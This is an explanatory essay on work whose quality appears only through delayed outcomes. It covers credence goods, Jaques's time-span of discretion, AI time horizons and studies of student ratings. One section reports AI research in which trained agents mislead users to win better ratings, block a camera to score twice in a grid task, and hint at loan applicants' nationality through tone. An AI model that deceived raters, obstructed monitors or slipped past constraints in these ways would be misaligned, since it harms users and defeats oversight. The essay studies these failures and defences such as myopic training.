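# Tasks whose quality is revealed only by delayed consequences

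## What kinds of work cannot be judged on delivery?

The quality of some work shows only in its later consequences. Examples include a financial plan, whose worth depends on what happens in the decades after the client signs it, and software that other people will have to change. Anyone who grades such work on delivery does so before most of the evidence exists.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how often later changes succeed on code written by humans and on code written by coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own. In one case, a human developer and an agent each wrote a version of a function in the programming language Go. The function handles heartbeats, the periodic signals that show a running program is still working. Both versions passed the same tests, but when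 no error occurred, the human's version stored the latest heartbeat and the agent's version returned without storing it. An agent then received the same follow-up request for each version. Its change to the agent-written version returned an empty heartbeat date and failed the new test.

The first round of tests was an immediate evaluation, a judgement of work at or soon after delivery, before anyone knows its consequences. What happened to the follow-up request was a delayed outcome, the later consequence that settles how good the work was. Both versions got the same mark in the tests, so even a careful reading of the results could not have told them apart. A reviewer comparing the two texts line by line could have spotted the missing heartbeat, but would still have had to guess that somebody would need it.

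### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied the same problem from the buyer's side. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities and experience qualities. Buyers can determine search qualities by inspecting a product before they pay, and his example is the style of a dress. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after buying the product.

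Nelson cared about the distinction because it determines how much power buyers have over sellers. If an advertisement misdescribes a dress, the customer sees the discrepancy in the shop, and the seller has lost credibility and wasted time on someone who will not buy. A customer misled about tuna can mainly respond by refusing the brand next time. Nelson thought this was enough to keep sellers truthful about what a product is for, because a maker of stomach remedies gains little from attracting people with athlete's foot. But it does not make a claim to be the "most soothing" remedy informative, because the maker of the least soothing one has the same incentive to print it.

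The threat of losing repeat customers works well for tuna because buyers learn how good it is at dinner and buy again a week later. The threat is much weaker when quality takes ten years to judge, or when the customer buys only once in a lifetime.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a further class, credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a car that needs only an adjustment to its motor. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the customer can see that the fault has gone but cannot tell that the adjustment would have worked just as well.

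A dishonest or careless garage can make too small a repair (undertreatment), make too large a repair (overtreatment), or do the small job and bill for the large one (overcharging). The customer discovers undertreatment when the car breaks down again, but can't detect overtreatment or overcharging from how the car drives. This is why customers have long been advised to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. The old part proves that a replacement took place and, to a customer who can interpret the damage, that the car needed it.

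Medical work is also hard to judge from its outcome. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily does just as well afterwards as one who needed the operation. Nor does a bad outcome prove bad work, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One would expect this gap if surgeons overtreat patients who cannot check their advice, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in health or in willingness to have surgery.

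The term "credence good" has two uses. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces two strands of research back to Darby and Karni, one on buyers who do not know what they need and the other on qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. The second use is broader. It covers a homeowner who knows exactly what she needs, such as a roof that lasts forty years, but cannot tell whether she has got it.

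Work with delayed outcomes can therefore be either an experience good, in Nelson's terms, or a credence good, in Darby and Karni's. The Go function was an experience good with a long wait, since its owner discovered its quality one request later. The patient may never learn just by waiting that the appendix operation was needless. Showing that takes a different kind of evidence, such as a second surgeon's reading of the file.

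### Quality as a bundle

The word "qualities" matters in Nelson's phrase "search and experience qualities" because a single purchase usually has several kinds. A patient visiting the doctor knows the opening hours beforehand, notices the doctor's courtesy at once, and learns within a day or so whether a painkiller works. The effect of blood-pressure tablets on stroke takes years to become clear, if it ever does, because a patient who never has a stroke cannot know whether the tablets were the reason. A patient who fills in a satisfaction form on the way out can report on the doctor's courtesy but can only guess whether the tablets will work.

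It is more useful to ask how much of a task's value shows late than to ask whether a whole field, such as medicine or software, can be judged on delivery, because tasks within a field differ. Setting a broken finger and choosing a drug for the next twenty years are both medicine, but the results of the first show much sooner. In software, little of the quality of a script that somebody runs once and deletes shows late, whereas much of the quality of a library that a hundred other programs depend on does.

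There is a simple way to write this down. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study AI systems that give advice, and they define the value of a piece of advice to its user as a discounted sum of everything that happens to the user afterwards. Counting time from the end of the conversation, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the benefit or harm at one moment, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. The sum runs long enough for the consequences to arrive. For advice of this sort, the whole of it still lies ahead when the user rates the conversation. Most other work pays out partly before the rating and partly after it, and the larger the second part, the more the rating is a forecast.

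A chatbot's advice on which television to buy gives the user almost no value until the television is installed, unlike a limerick, which gives nearly all its value when the user reads it.

### Training on ratings

The distinction matters for AI because developers use ratings to train their systems as well as to grade them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common form, the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of their advice tasks, using a large language model in place of human raters.

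In most RLHF, the rater judges an answer without seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that an answer's usefulness often lies in those consequences, so the rater has to predict them, and the answer influences the prediction. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop stocks none. If a model says that two of the shop's televisions have it, the customer will be pleased until the television arrives. Training on ratings of the conversation can therefore reward a model for giving better advice or for making customers more optimistic, and Liang and colleagues found that it rewarded the optimism in their simulated shops.

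Tasks with several steps raise a second difficulty. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and the rewards that come after it. It maximises a sum of the same form as the one above, except that each r is now a reward the trainer gives. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so it rewards each step only for its immediate evaluation.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which an agent moves around a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode as soon as it detects a block going in, so an agent that leaves the camera's view clear can score only once. But if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put both blocks in the hole and score twice.

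Blocking the camera immediately loses the agent a few hundredths of a point, and is worthwhile only because of the extra point it gains later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier moves credit for that point, so the agent learns to block the camera. Myopic training never gives them that credit.

If people take the camera's place, a system that gains nothing from their later ratings has no reason to manipulate them. This is the main attraction of myopic training, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of the claim. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could do better by its own objective by controlling that thing directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent this incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the end of the task, while their myopic scheme limits it to the present step's state and rewards.

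The protection works even if nobody notices the manipulation. Developers usually deal with a cheating system by changing the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour, but they can do this only for behaviour they spot. Farquhar and colleagues expect more bad behaviour to go unnoticed as systems learn strategies that people do not understand.

Myopic training does nothing to stop cheating within a single step, as in the television answer, because the system still has every incentive to flatter or mislead the person rating the present answer. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues cite a worry from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, that a model might pursue multi-step schemes for reasons it picked up elsewhere in training, even if this part of training never rewarded them.

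### Why delayed quality is the price

The grid also shows a drawback of myopic training. Pushing a block *towards* the hole also loses 0.01 points a move and is rewarded only at the end, so an agent that learns from immediate reward alone has no more reason to do it than to block the camera. This kind of training can't distinguish honest groundwork from a set-up for cheating, because the reward for both comes later. The same problem arises with the Go function, where storing the heartbeat was useful only for the next request, so a training signal that stops at the first round of tests doesn't reward it.

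Farquhar and colleagues try to recover part of the loss by adding a second reward, which they call non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate straight away. The overseer can take as long as necessary, and might open a prediction market or commission a research team, but the estimate should not use the observed result of the agent's action.

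One experiment tested what happens when approval depends on results again. In a simulated loan office, an agent had to summarise each application without including the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When approval came from an overseer's judgement of the summary, the agent left nationality out. When approval came from giving the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the copy's decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The cheating returned even though freezing the copy had prevented it and the agent from adapting to each other.

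When training ignores outcomes, the agent learns to produce the delayed benefits that an overseer can foresee and gets no credit for the rest. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves one at a time would have given it a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method.

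Board games are easy to judge because their rules define exactly who won. In a loan office or a hospital, a strategy that baffles the experts and scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a gap in the scoring, and the overseer cannot always tell which. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the undetected cheating would be and on how much of the task's value is both slow to appear and hard to foresee. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised closer monitoring first for the systems of the day and did not recommend their method for them. They developed it for much more capable systems, whose cheating people might no longer catch.

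## How does feedback delay differ from task length and from difficulty of checking?

People use phrases like "long-term" and "hard to judge" for three different properties: how long a task takes, how long its consequences take to appear, and how hard its result is to check. Feedback can take much more or much less time than the task itself. A doctor can choose a drug in a minute and wait ten years to learn whether it was the right one, while a mathematician can spend a year on a proof that a computer checks in seconds.

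Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Feedback latency is the time from finishing the work until there is enough evidence for someone to distinguish good work from bad with a stated confidence. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check the work once the relevant evidence exists.

| Work | Task length | Feedback latency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long proof written for a computer checker | A year | Seconds | Easy |
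| Prescription to prevent strokes | A minute | Ten years | Fairly easy across many patients, nearly impossible for one |
| Short poem | An afternoon | None | Contested |
| Company strategy | Months | Years | Contested |

The computer checks only that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but that requires no waiting either. Readers of the poem have all the evidence as soon as they finish it. They may disagree about how good the poem is, and no later event will settle the argument. The strategy is the worst case because the directors wait years for the results and then argue about whether the profits came from the strategy or from a growing market.

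Feedback delay, task length and difficulty of checking tend to occur together across occupations, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A faster worker reduces only task length. If a program writes a prescription in one second instead of sixty, the drug still takes just as long to work, so the doctor learns the outcome only 59 seconds sooner.

### What the wait consists of

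To judge the prescription, the doctor first has to wait for strokes to happen, or for enough time to pass without them. One patient's history proves little, so the doctor also needs enough patients to tell a real difference between the treated and the untreated from chance. Even a clear difference may have another cause, such as the treated patients giving up smoking.

Suppose that judging the tablets fairly requires following 1,000 patients for ten years each. A doctor who starts 50 patients a year on the tablets needs 20 years to enrol them all and another ten to finish following the last one. A hundred such doctors pooling their records can enrol 1,000 patients in about ten weeks. Pooling removes nearly 20 years of the delay but not the ten years of follow-up. A much larger group would have enough strokes to analyse within two years, but two years of follow-up would not reveal a side effect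 that takes eight years to develop.

The doctors need an early proxy to shorten the wait, something they can measure soon in place of the delayed outcome, such as blood pressure after a month. Neither the proxy nor the larger group separates the effect of the tablets from the effect of giving up smoking. For that, the doctors need a fair comparison. Ideally, they would draw lots to decide who gets the tablets, so that about as many people give up smoking in each group. A company can't compare two versions of its own future, but it can try a new pricing policy in some regions and keep the old one elsewhere.

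The number of cases a checker needs depends on how small a fault they want to detect. If results typically vary by σ from case to case, and good work beats bad work by δ on average, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to (σ/δ)², so halving δ quadruples it. The same task can therefore have a short feedback delay for large faults and a long one for small faults. A hospital learns within a day that a surgeon operated on the wrong leg, but showing that a surgeon's patients do slightly worse than average may take more cases than the surgeon handles in a career. Skilled investors are hard to tell from lucky ones for the same reason.

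### Jaques's time-span of discretion

The psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques tried to measure a delay of this kind in the 1950s. He was a consultant to Glacier Metal, a British maker of metal parts whose staff repeatedly quarrelled over pay differences, and he wanted one scale for every job. He thought the main burden of any job was the judgement it demanded. Nobody can measure judgement directly, but one can measure how long people rely on their own judgement before a superior steps in, which Jaques called the time-span of discretion.

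Jaques's first version measured the time up to a "review point". Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, a Berkeley evaluation with the same title as Jaques's 1956 book, explain that this was the moment when slightly substandard work would have accumulated enough for the manager to notice. It was neither a formal appraisal nor an inspection.

In Jaques's example, a clerk checks invoices. His manager could not say at first how many a day would be too few, because some invoices take seconds and others an hour or more. The interviewer suggested numbers from one a day to a thousand until the manager settled on 30 to 35. If the clerk slips to 28 or 29 a day, he will have checked about 285 after two working weeks instead of at least 300. The manager might need another week or two to be certain that something is wrong, so the review point comes four working weeks after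 the clerk slowed down.

In this case the manager can count the invoices every evening and doesn't have to wait for any event. The manager needs all four weeks to collect enough daily counts to tell a slow clerk from a run of awkward invoices. If the clerk had checked only five a day, the manager would have noticed much sooner.

Jaques's review point was close to feedback latency. He later replaced it with the date by which the manager wanted the task finished, and for most jobs above the shop floor he took the longest task as the measure of the whole job. This merged feedback latency with the duration of the work. The two are the same for a report that the manager can judge fully on the day it arrives, but not for the prescription. A deadline also reveals lateness better than it reveals poor quality. Laner and colleagues point out that slightly substandard quality is usually discovered later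 than slightly slow work, and "sometimes very much later".

The new measure wasn't task length in the sense used here either, because it counted calendar time. Jaques had found a plant manager with tasks lasting two, three and five years. These were projects, such as extending the plant, that took up much less of the manager's time than running it. Laner and colleagues found no task longer than a year and a half in running the plant, which was the main part of the job. An interviewer who heard only about that part would therefore have understated the level of the job by at least 70 per cent.

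Laner and colleagues had tested Jaques's method over 18 months, including in factories around San Francisco Bay. They agreed that it produced measurements rather than ratings, and called it a "valuable tool" for analysing organisations. They found that it worked best above the level of wage earners, where it had no serious competitor. They found it weak among wage earners, partly because people whose jobs had the same time-span disagreed widely about what pay would be fair. They also distrusted its reliance on one extreme value, the longest task. Jaques's rounding rules implied errors of about 20 per cent in either direction, and analysts sometimes disagreed by more.

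They preferred Jaques's original version but understood why he had given it up. Measuring feedback latency directly means waiting for the feedback to arrive. The original version required data on at least two complete cycles of a job's tasks, and one cycle of a vice-president's job could last five to seven years.

Both meanings of "time-span" stayed in use. Worth and Brooks (1983), in *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, interviewed US Army and Coast Guard commanders and defined it as the longest period a subordinate works alone before the manager intervenes. Craddock and Koplowitz, in *FAQ about Requisite Organization*, a guide to Jaques's theory by two of its advocates, define it as the length of the longest task a manager assigns. They also argue that employees should answer for their effort and judgement rather than their results, because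 nobody can separate one person's contribution from that of the equipment, materials and methods behind the same output. If they are right, waiting longer for results won't show how well an employee worked, because the results still can't be attributed to one person.

### Effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a related quantity, effective horizon length, to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", a system able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Training changes a model in many small steps, and the effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change was an improvement. Cotra put it at about one token (a word or piece of a word) for learning to write grammatical English, but thought it might be months or years for learning to pick up new skills as efficiently as people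 do.

Her estimate of the computation needed for training is

F × H × KP^α

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience and H is the effective horizon length in seconds. KP^α is the number of such horizons that training requires. It grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the model, at a rate that K and α set.

H multiplies everything else in the formula, so it greatly affects the cost. For a fairly small model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, Cotra sets H at one hour and estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the price she assumes. With H at one second, the same formula gives about $56,000. For transformative AI, she considers horizons from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimates range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on the horizon.

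These are "subjective" seconds, which count the model's experience at human speed. Developers can run a model much faster than that, and Cotra imagines one spending several subjective years on a theorem or a novel in a few hours of real time. This works only if the feedback can be sped up too. Developers might be able to simulate ten years in a clinic in an afternoon, but they would have to wait ten years to see how real patients fared over that time.

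A long task can also have a short effective horizon. Cotra puts a typical match of the video game Dota at about 20 minutes, yet OpenAI's program became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. She gives a toy example in which an agent must learn to control its limbs, where feedback comes after one step, and to keep going left, which pays off only after 10,000 steps. If the two skills take up N and M parts of what the model has to learn, the effective horizon might be

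(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With 99 parts for the limbs and one for the direction, this comes to about 101 steps. Cotra was unsure how well the example represented real training.

Later work suggests that multiplying by the full horizon may overstate training requirements. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses reinforcement-learning results that imply lower requirements than this rule, but those results leave out the effect of sparse rewards, which could raise the requirements again. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that developers can also do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little data from the long one. The largest error in Cotra's forecast concerned algorithmic progress rather than the horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and they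 improved by 200 per cent.

### Delay as a cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put feedback latency directly into a price. In their economic model, the cost for a person to verify a task is

c = w(S) × t / S

Here t is the time until the true outcome is known, S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the pay for someone with that experience. The paper's examples of t range from milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects to years for a venture capital investment.

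Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait for feedback in the cost of checking, so doubling the wait doubles the cost. An investor doesn't spend the whole wait reading the business plan, but she is liable throughout for an error that nobody has found yet. Experience lowers the cost by helping her foresee how the investment will turn out, but it also raises her pay. If doubling her experience quadruples her pay, the check becomes twice as expensive.

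The model treats delay and complexity separately. A second formula gives the cost of automating a task, which rises with the number of subtle variables that determine the right answer and falls as computing power and knowledge grow. A task can therefore become cheap to automate while remaining expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many such tasks without checking the results.

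But Catalini and colleagues' formula merges delay with verifiability. Under the formula, checking the poem would cost nothing however long the judges argued, because its t is zero. The benefit of experience is also least certain where the delay is longest, since someone who waits ten years for each result can learn from only a few in a career and may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Catalini and colleagues assume the formula in their theory and do not derive it from measurements of what checking costs.

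### What METR's time horizon measures

The word "horizon" has another meaning in the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take skilled people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran AI agents on all of them, and fitted a curve to each agent's results. In that curve the chance of success on a task of length t is

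1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". With β at 1, the agent would succeed on a third of tasks twice that long.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty). Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached around 12 hours. In May 2026 METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had grown by then, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on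 time horizon results* (2026) still lists only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

All these hours measure how long a human takes to do the task, not how long an agent takes, which is usually much less, or how long anyone waits afterwards to see whether the work was good. Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that a program could score automatically, so the result was available as soon as the agent finished. On their scale, writing the prescription would be a one-minute task, far within the horizon of today's leading models. But it could not be included in their suite, because no program could score it by what happens to the patient over the next ten years.

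Kwa and colleagues examined some related difficulties, which they called "messiness". *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post on their paper, reports that the 16 messiness factors include not knowing whether your actions caused an event and not being able to measure success easily. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison cannot show how agents do when it takes years to find out how good their work was.

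A 50 per cent success rate is also much less useful when feedback is slow. If a program can test the work in seconds, the user can discard failures and try again. A doctor with two prescriptions, one of them wrong, can't tell that day which one to discard. METR notes that some tasks that are hard to verify, or where reliability is critical, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, scored with almost no errors.

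## When does an early verdict point the wrong way?

People who cannot wait for the delayed outcome have to choose by an early rating. If the rating has little to do with eventual value, they do little better, on average, than if they had picked at random. They do worse than random if highly rated work tends to turn out worse than the rest.

### Choosing by rating

Suppose a company has ten designs for a factory and will build the one that engineers rate highest. The designs' eventual values average $100 million, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $20 million.

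How well this works depends on the correlation r between ratings and eventual values. A correlation of 1 means that value rises exactly in line with the rating, 0 means that there is no such relation, and −1 means that value falls exactly in line with it. Assume that ratings and values are jointly normal, so that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them. A design rated one standard deviation above average will then be worth, on average, r standard deviations more than the average design. The expected gain over a random pick is

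r × σ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of value and m is how many standard deviations the highest of N ratings lies above the average. For ten designs m is about 1.54, and for a hundred it is about 2.51. A company that could foresee the values would gain σ × m, so one that chooses by rating captures a fraction r of the gain from perfect choice.

| Correlation of rating with value | Expected value, best-rated of 10 | Expected value, best-rated of 100 |
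|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect foresight) | $130.8 million | $150.2 million |
| 0.3 | $109.2 million | $115.0 million |
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| −0.3 | $90.8 million | $85.0 million |

When r is 0.3, the company gets less than a third of the possible gain, but it can make up some of the shortfall by considering more designs. When r is −0.3, considering another 90 designs lowers the factory's expected value by almost $6 million. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital that chooses doctors by patient satisfaction.

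The company would struggle to tell whether its ratings were helping or harming its choices. If r is the correlation between a design's rating and its value, the higher-rated of two designs is also the more valuable with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is about 60 per cent when r is 0.3 and 40 per cent when r is −0.3, a difference too small to detect from a few successes or failures. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 4/r² cases to tell a correlation from zero, or about 45 cases for a correlation of 0.3 and 400 for one of 0.1. Each case needs a known outcome as well as a rating, so if a factory's value takes ten years to become clear, the company could be choosing by a harmful rating for at least that long before it finds out.

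### When early success is a bad sign

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, give an example of how good work can look worse at first. A worker chooses once, unseen by the employer, between a short-term action and a more demanding long-term action that the employer would prefer. Each period then brings a success or a failure. The short-term action succeeds with probability 1/2 in every period, and the long-term action succeeds in period t with probability

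1 − ρ^t

where ρ is a number between 1/2 and 1. The closer ρ is to 1, the longer the better action takes to start working. With ρ at 0.9, the two actions compare as follows.

| Period | Chance of success, short-term | Chance of success, long-term | Expected successes so far, short-term | Expected successes so far, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 50% | 47% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
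| 7 | 50% | 52% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 50% | 75% | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 14 | 50% | 77% | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 10.0 | 12.1 |

The worse action, the short-term one, is more likely to succeed in each period up to the sixth. Its expected total stays ahead through period 13 because the long-term action has to make up for its slow start. If the project ended after 13 periods and every success were worth the same, the short-term action would be the better choice.

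Suppose an employer has two workers, one taking each action, and promotes whoever has more successes after six periods. The worker taking the short-term action will be ahead 67 per cent of the time, behind 15 per cent and tied 18 per cent. This employer would usually promote the wrong person, even though every success was real and accurately reported.

Early results mislead an employer only if she treats success as a sign of quality. If she knows the process, she can learn from them. Suppose she initially thinks the two actions are equally likely. A success in the first period is five times as likely under the short-term action, so it should lower her estimate that the worker took the long-term action from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. Three failures in a row at the start should instead raise it to about 81 per cent. From period 7 onwards, successes are evidence for the long-term action.

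But she has to know ρ to read the results correctly. If ρ is 0.6, the long-term action succeeds 64 per cent of the time in period 2, so a success then is a good sign. If ρ is 0.9, it succeeds only 19 per cent of the time, so a success is a bad sign. She can learn ρ by following earlier projects for long enough, but that doesn't help with a new kind of work.

The employer also could not safely act on what she knows by rewarding failure. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp show that, if the worker doesn't mind risk, an employer should pay a bonus only for the record that points most strongly to the action she wants. During the first six periods of this example, that record is an unbroken run of failures. In the model the worker acts only once and cannot sabotage the results, but a real worker could fail on purpose. This is a practical reason to pay later. The paper's own reason is that the record becomes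 more informative with time.

### Teachers and later courses

University teaching offers a test of early ratings, because students rate a course as it ends and then take others that build on it. Good students may seek out good teachers, so a teacher's results partly reflect who signed up. Carrell and West (2010) avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by using records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar there assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses.

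They concentrated on introductory calculus, where all the professors followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. Each professor marked one question for all the students, so a lenient professor could do little to raise the grades of his own class. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering that relied on calculus, whether or not they had enjoyed it.

Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on grades in calculus and in later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus was about 0.6 per cent of the points.

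Students tended to give higher ratings to professors whose students did well in calculus and lower ratings to those whose students did well in later courses. Carrell and West ranked professors by how effectively students thought the professors had helped them learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with professors' effect on calculus grades and −0.31 with their effect on later grades. The pattern was the same for all six rating questions they reported, although three of the six negative relationships were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The professor with the worst effect on later grades ranked sixth in student ratings.

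If we take the −0.31 at face value, a department that hired the best-rated of ten such professors could expect one who was about half a standard deviation below average at preparing students for later courses. That would lower each student's later grades by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Carrell and West also conclude that professors who excel at raising current grades harm their students' later performance. The evidence for this is weaker. They report a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings of professors, but the rankings are based on noisy estimates for individual professors. Their direct estimate of the covariance between the two effects is −0.0004 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0051 to 0.0043), which implies a correlation of only about −0.15. Given the spreads they estimate for the two effects, a covariance of ±0.0026 would mean a perfect correlation, so the interval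 rules out almost nothing. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, more cautiously calls the result a "small negative correlation".

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, made a similar comparison at Bocconi University in Milan, where most graduates enter the ordinary job market rather than the armed forces. They followed the students who entered in 1998. The university had randomly assigned these students to a new class for each compulsory course. Classes in the same course and degree programme shared a syllabus and an exam. Students filled in anonymous questionnaires towards the end of term, before the exam, so they couldn't reward or punish teachers for the grades they got on it.

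Braga and colleagues found that, across 230 classes, the teachers who did most for later grades received worse ratings. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising later grades was rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to drop from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Ratings were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for a teacher one standard deviation better at raising grades in the course itself. These figures come from the 2011 version of the paper, and the researchers reported the negative relationship again in the version published in 2014.

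### Why students might prefer the worse teacher

Braga and colleagues explain their result with a model in which teachers divide their time between real teaching, which works only if students make an effort, and coaching for the exam, which needs no effort from them. A student's grade is

μ × h(e) + (1 − μ) × x

where μ is the share of real teaching, e is the student's effort, h(e) is the grade that this effort earns under real teaching, and x is the grade that coaching gives everyone. Students rate the teacher by their grade minus the cost of their effort, e²/(2η), where η is higher for abler students.

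In the simplest case, each unit of effort earns one point. One teacher only teaches, while another only coaches and gets every student 10 points. With the real teacher, a student's best choice of effort equals η, which is higher for abler students. An able student with η at 24 scores 24 points. Subtracting 12 for the burden of her effort leaves 12, which is more than the coach's 10, so she prefers the real teacher. A weaker student with η at 16 scores 16 points, and subtracting 8 for his effort leaves 8. He prefers the coach, although he would have scored six points more with the real teacher.

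The model predicts that more able students will give more accurate ratings, and Braga and colleagues found that ratings matched teachers' effect on later grades more closely in classes with many students who had high entry scores. They also found that students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. That day's weather can't have changed the quality of a whole term's teaching, so the ratings must partly reflect how students felt when they filled in the questionnaire.

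Another possible explanation is that students who learn little from a bad teacher work harder afterwards to catch up, which makes the bad teacher look good. Carrell and West mention this possibility but acknowledge that they can only speculate about what caused their results. Braga and colleagues tested for it by accounting for each student's grades in earlier courses, and their estimates of teachers' effectiveness changed little. But this test would miss extra effort by students whose grades had not suffered, for instance because the bad teacher had coached them well for the exam.

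Some Bocconi students may also have attended a different class from the one they were assigned. To check, Braga and colleagues looked for courses where one class was crowded and another nearly empty. Leaving out the five most uneven courses changed the estimates only slightly, though it made them less statistically significant. Both studies also use later grades to measure teaching. These grades are a better guide to lasting knowledge than end-of-course ratings, but they show little about students' careers, for which Braga and colleagues had only starting salaries.

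### Weak or negative?

Research in other settings has more often found ratings uninformative than harmful. In a 2008 version of their paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West called student evaluations "poor predictors" of achievement in later courses, which is milder than their negative finding for calculus. The Learning Scientists' *Teaching Effectiveness vs. Teaching Evaluations* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez, who state in its subtitle that ratings and student learning "are not related".

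De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2017), in *Measuring Up*, studied a required mathematics course at the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university in the United States. They found no significant correlation between end-of-course ratings and instructors' effect on later performance. They also found no conflict between results in the course and later results. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality*, which gives the sample as 339,844 students in 26,384 sections, reports that students of skilled instructors did better in the course and were also more likely to succeed in later ones.

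A simple calculation shows how both patterns could arise. Suppose that a teacher's effect on the current exam is s + d and the effect on later courses is s − d, where s is general skill and d is how far the teacher favours the exam at the expense of everything else. If s and d vary independently, with standard deviations S and D, the correlation between the two effects is

(S² − D²) / (S² + D²)

If teachers differ twice as much in skill as in how they divide their effort, exam results have a correlation of 0.6 with later results and are a good guide to them. If teachers differ twice as much in how they divide their effort as in skill, the correlation is −0.6. The same would hold for programmers who can spend an afternoon either on passing today's tests or on making the code easier to change.

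The Phoenix results look more like the case where skill varies most. At the Air Force Academy, every professor received a copy of the exam in advance and decided how much of the course to spend on it, so d could vary a lot. This may explain the difference, but neither study measured how teachers divided their effort.

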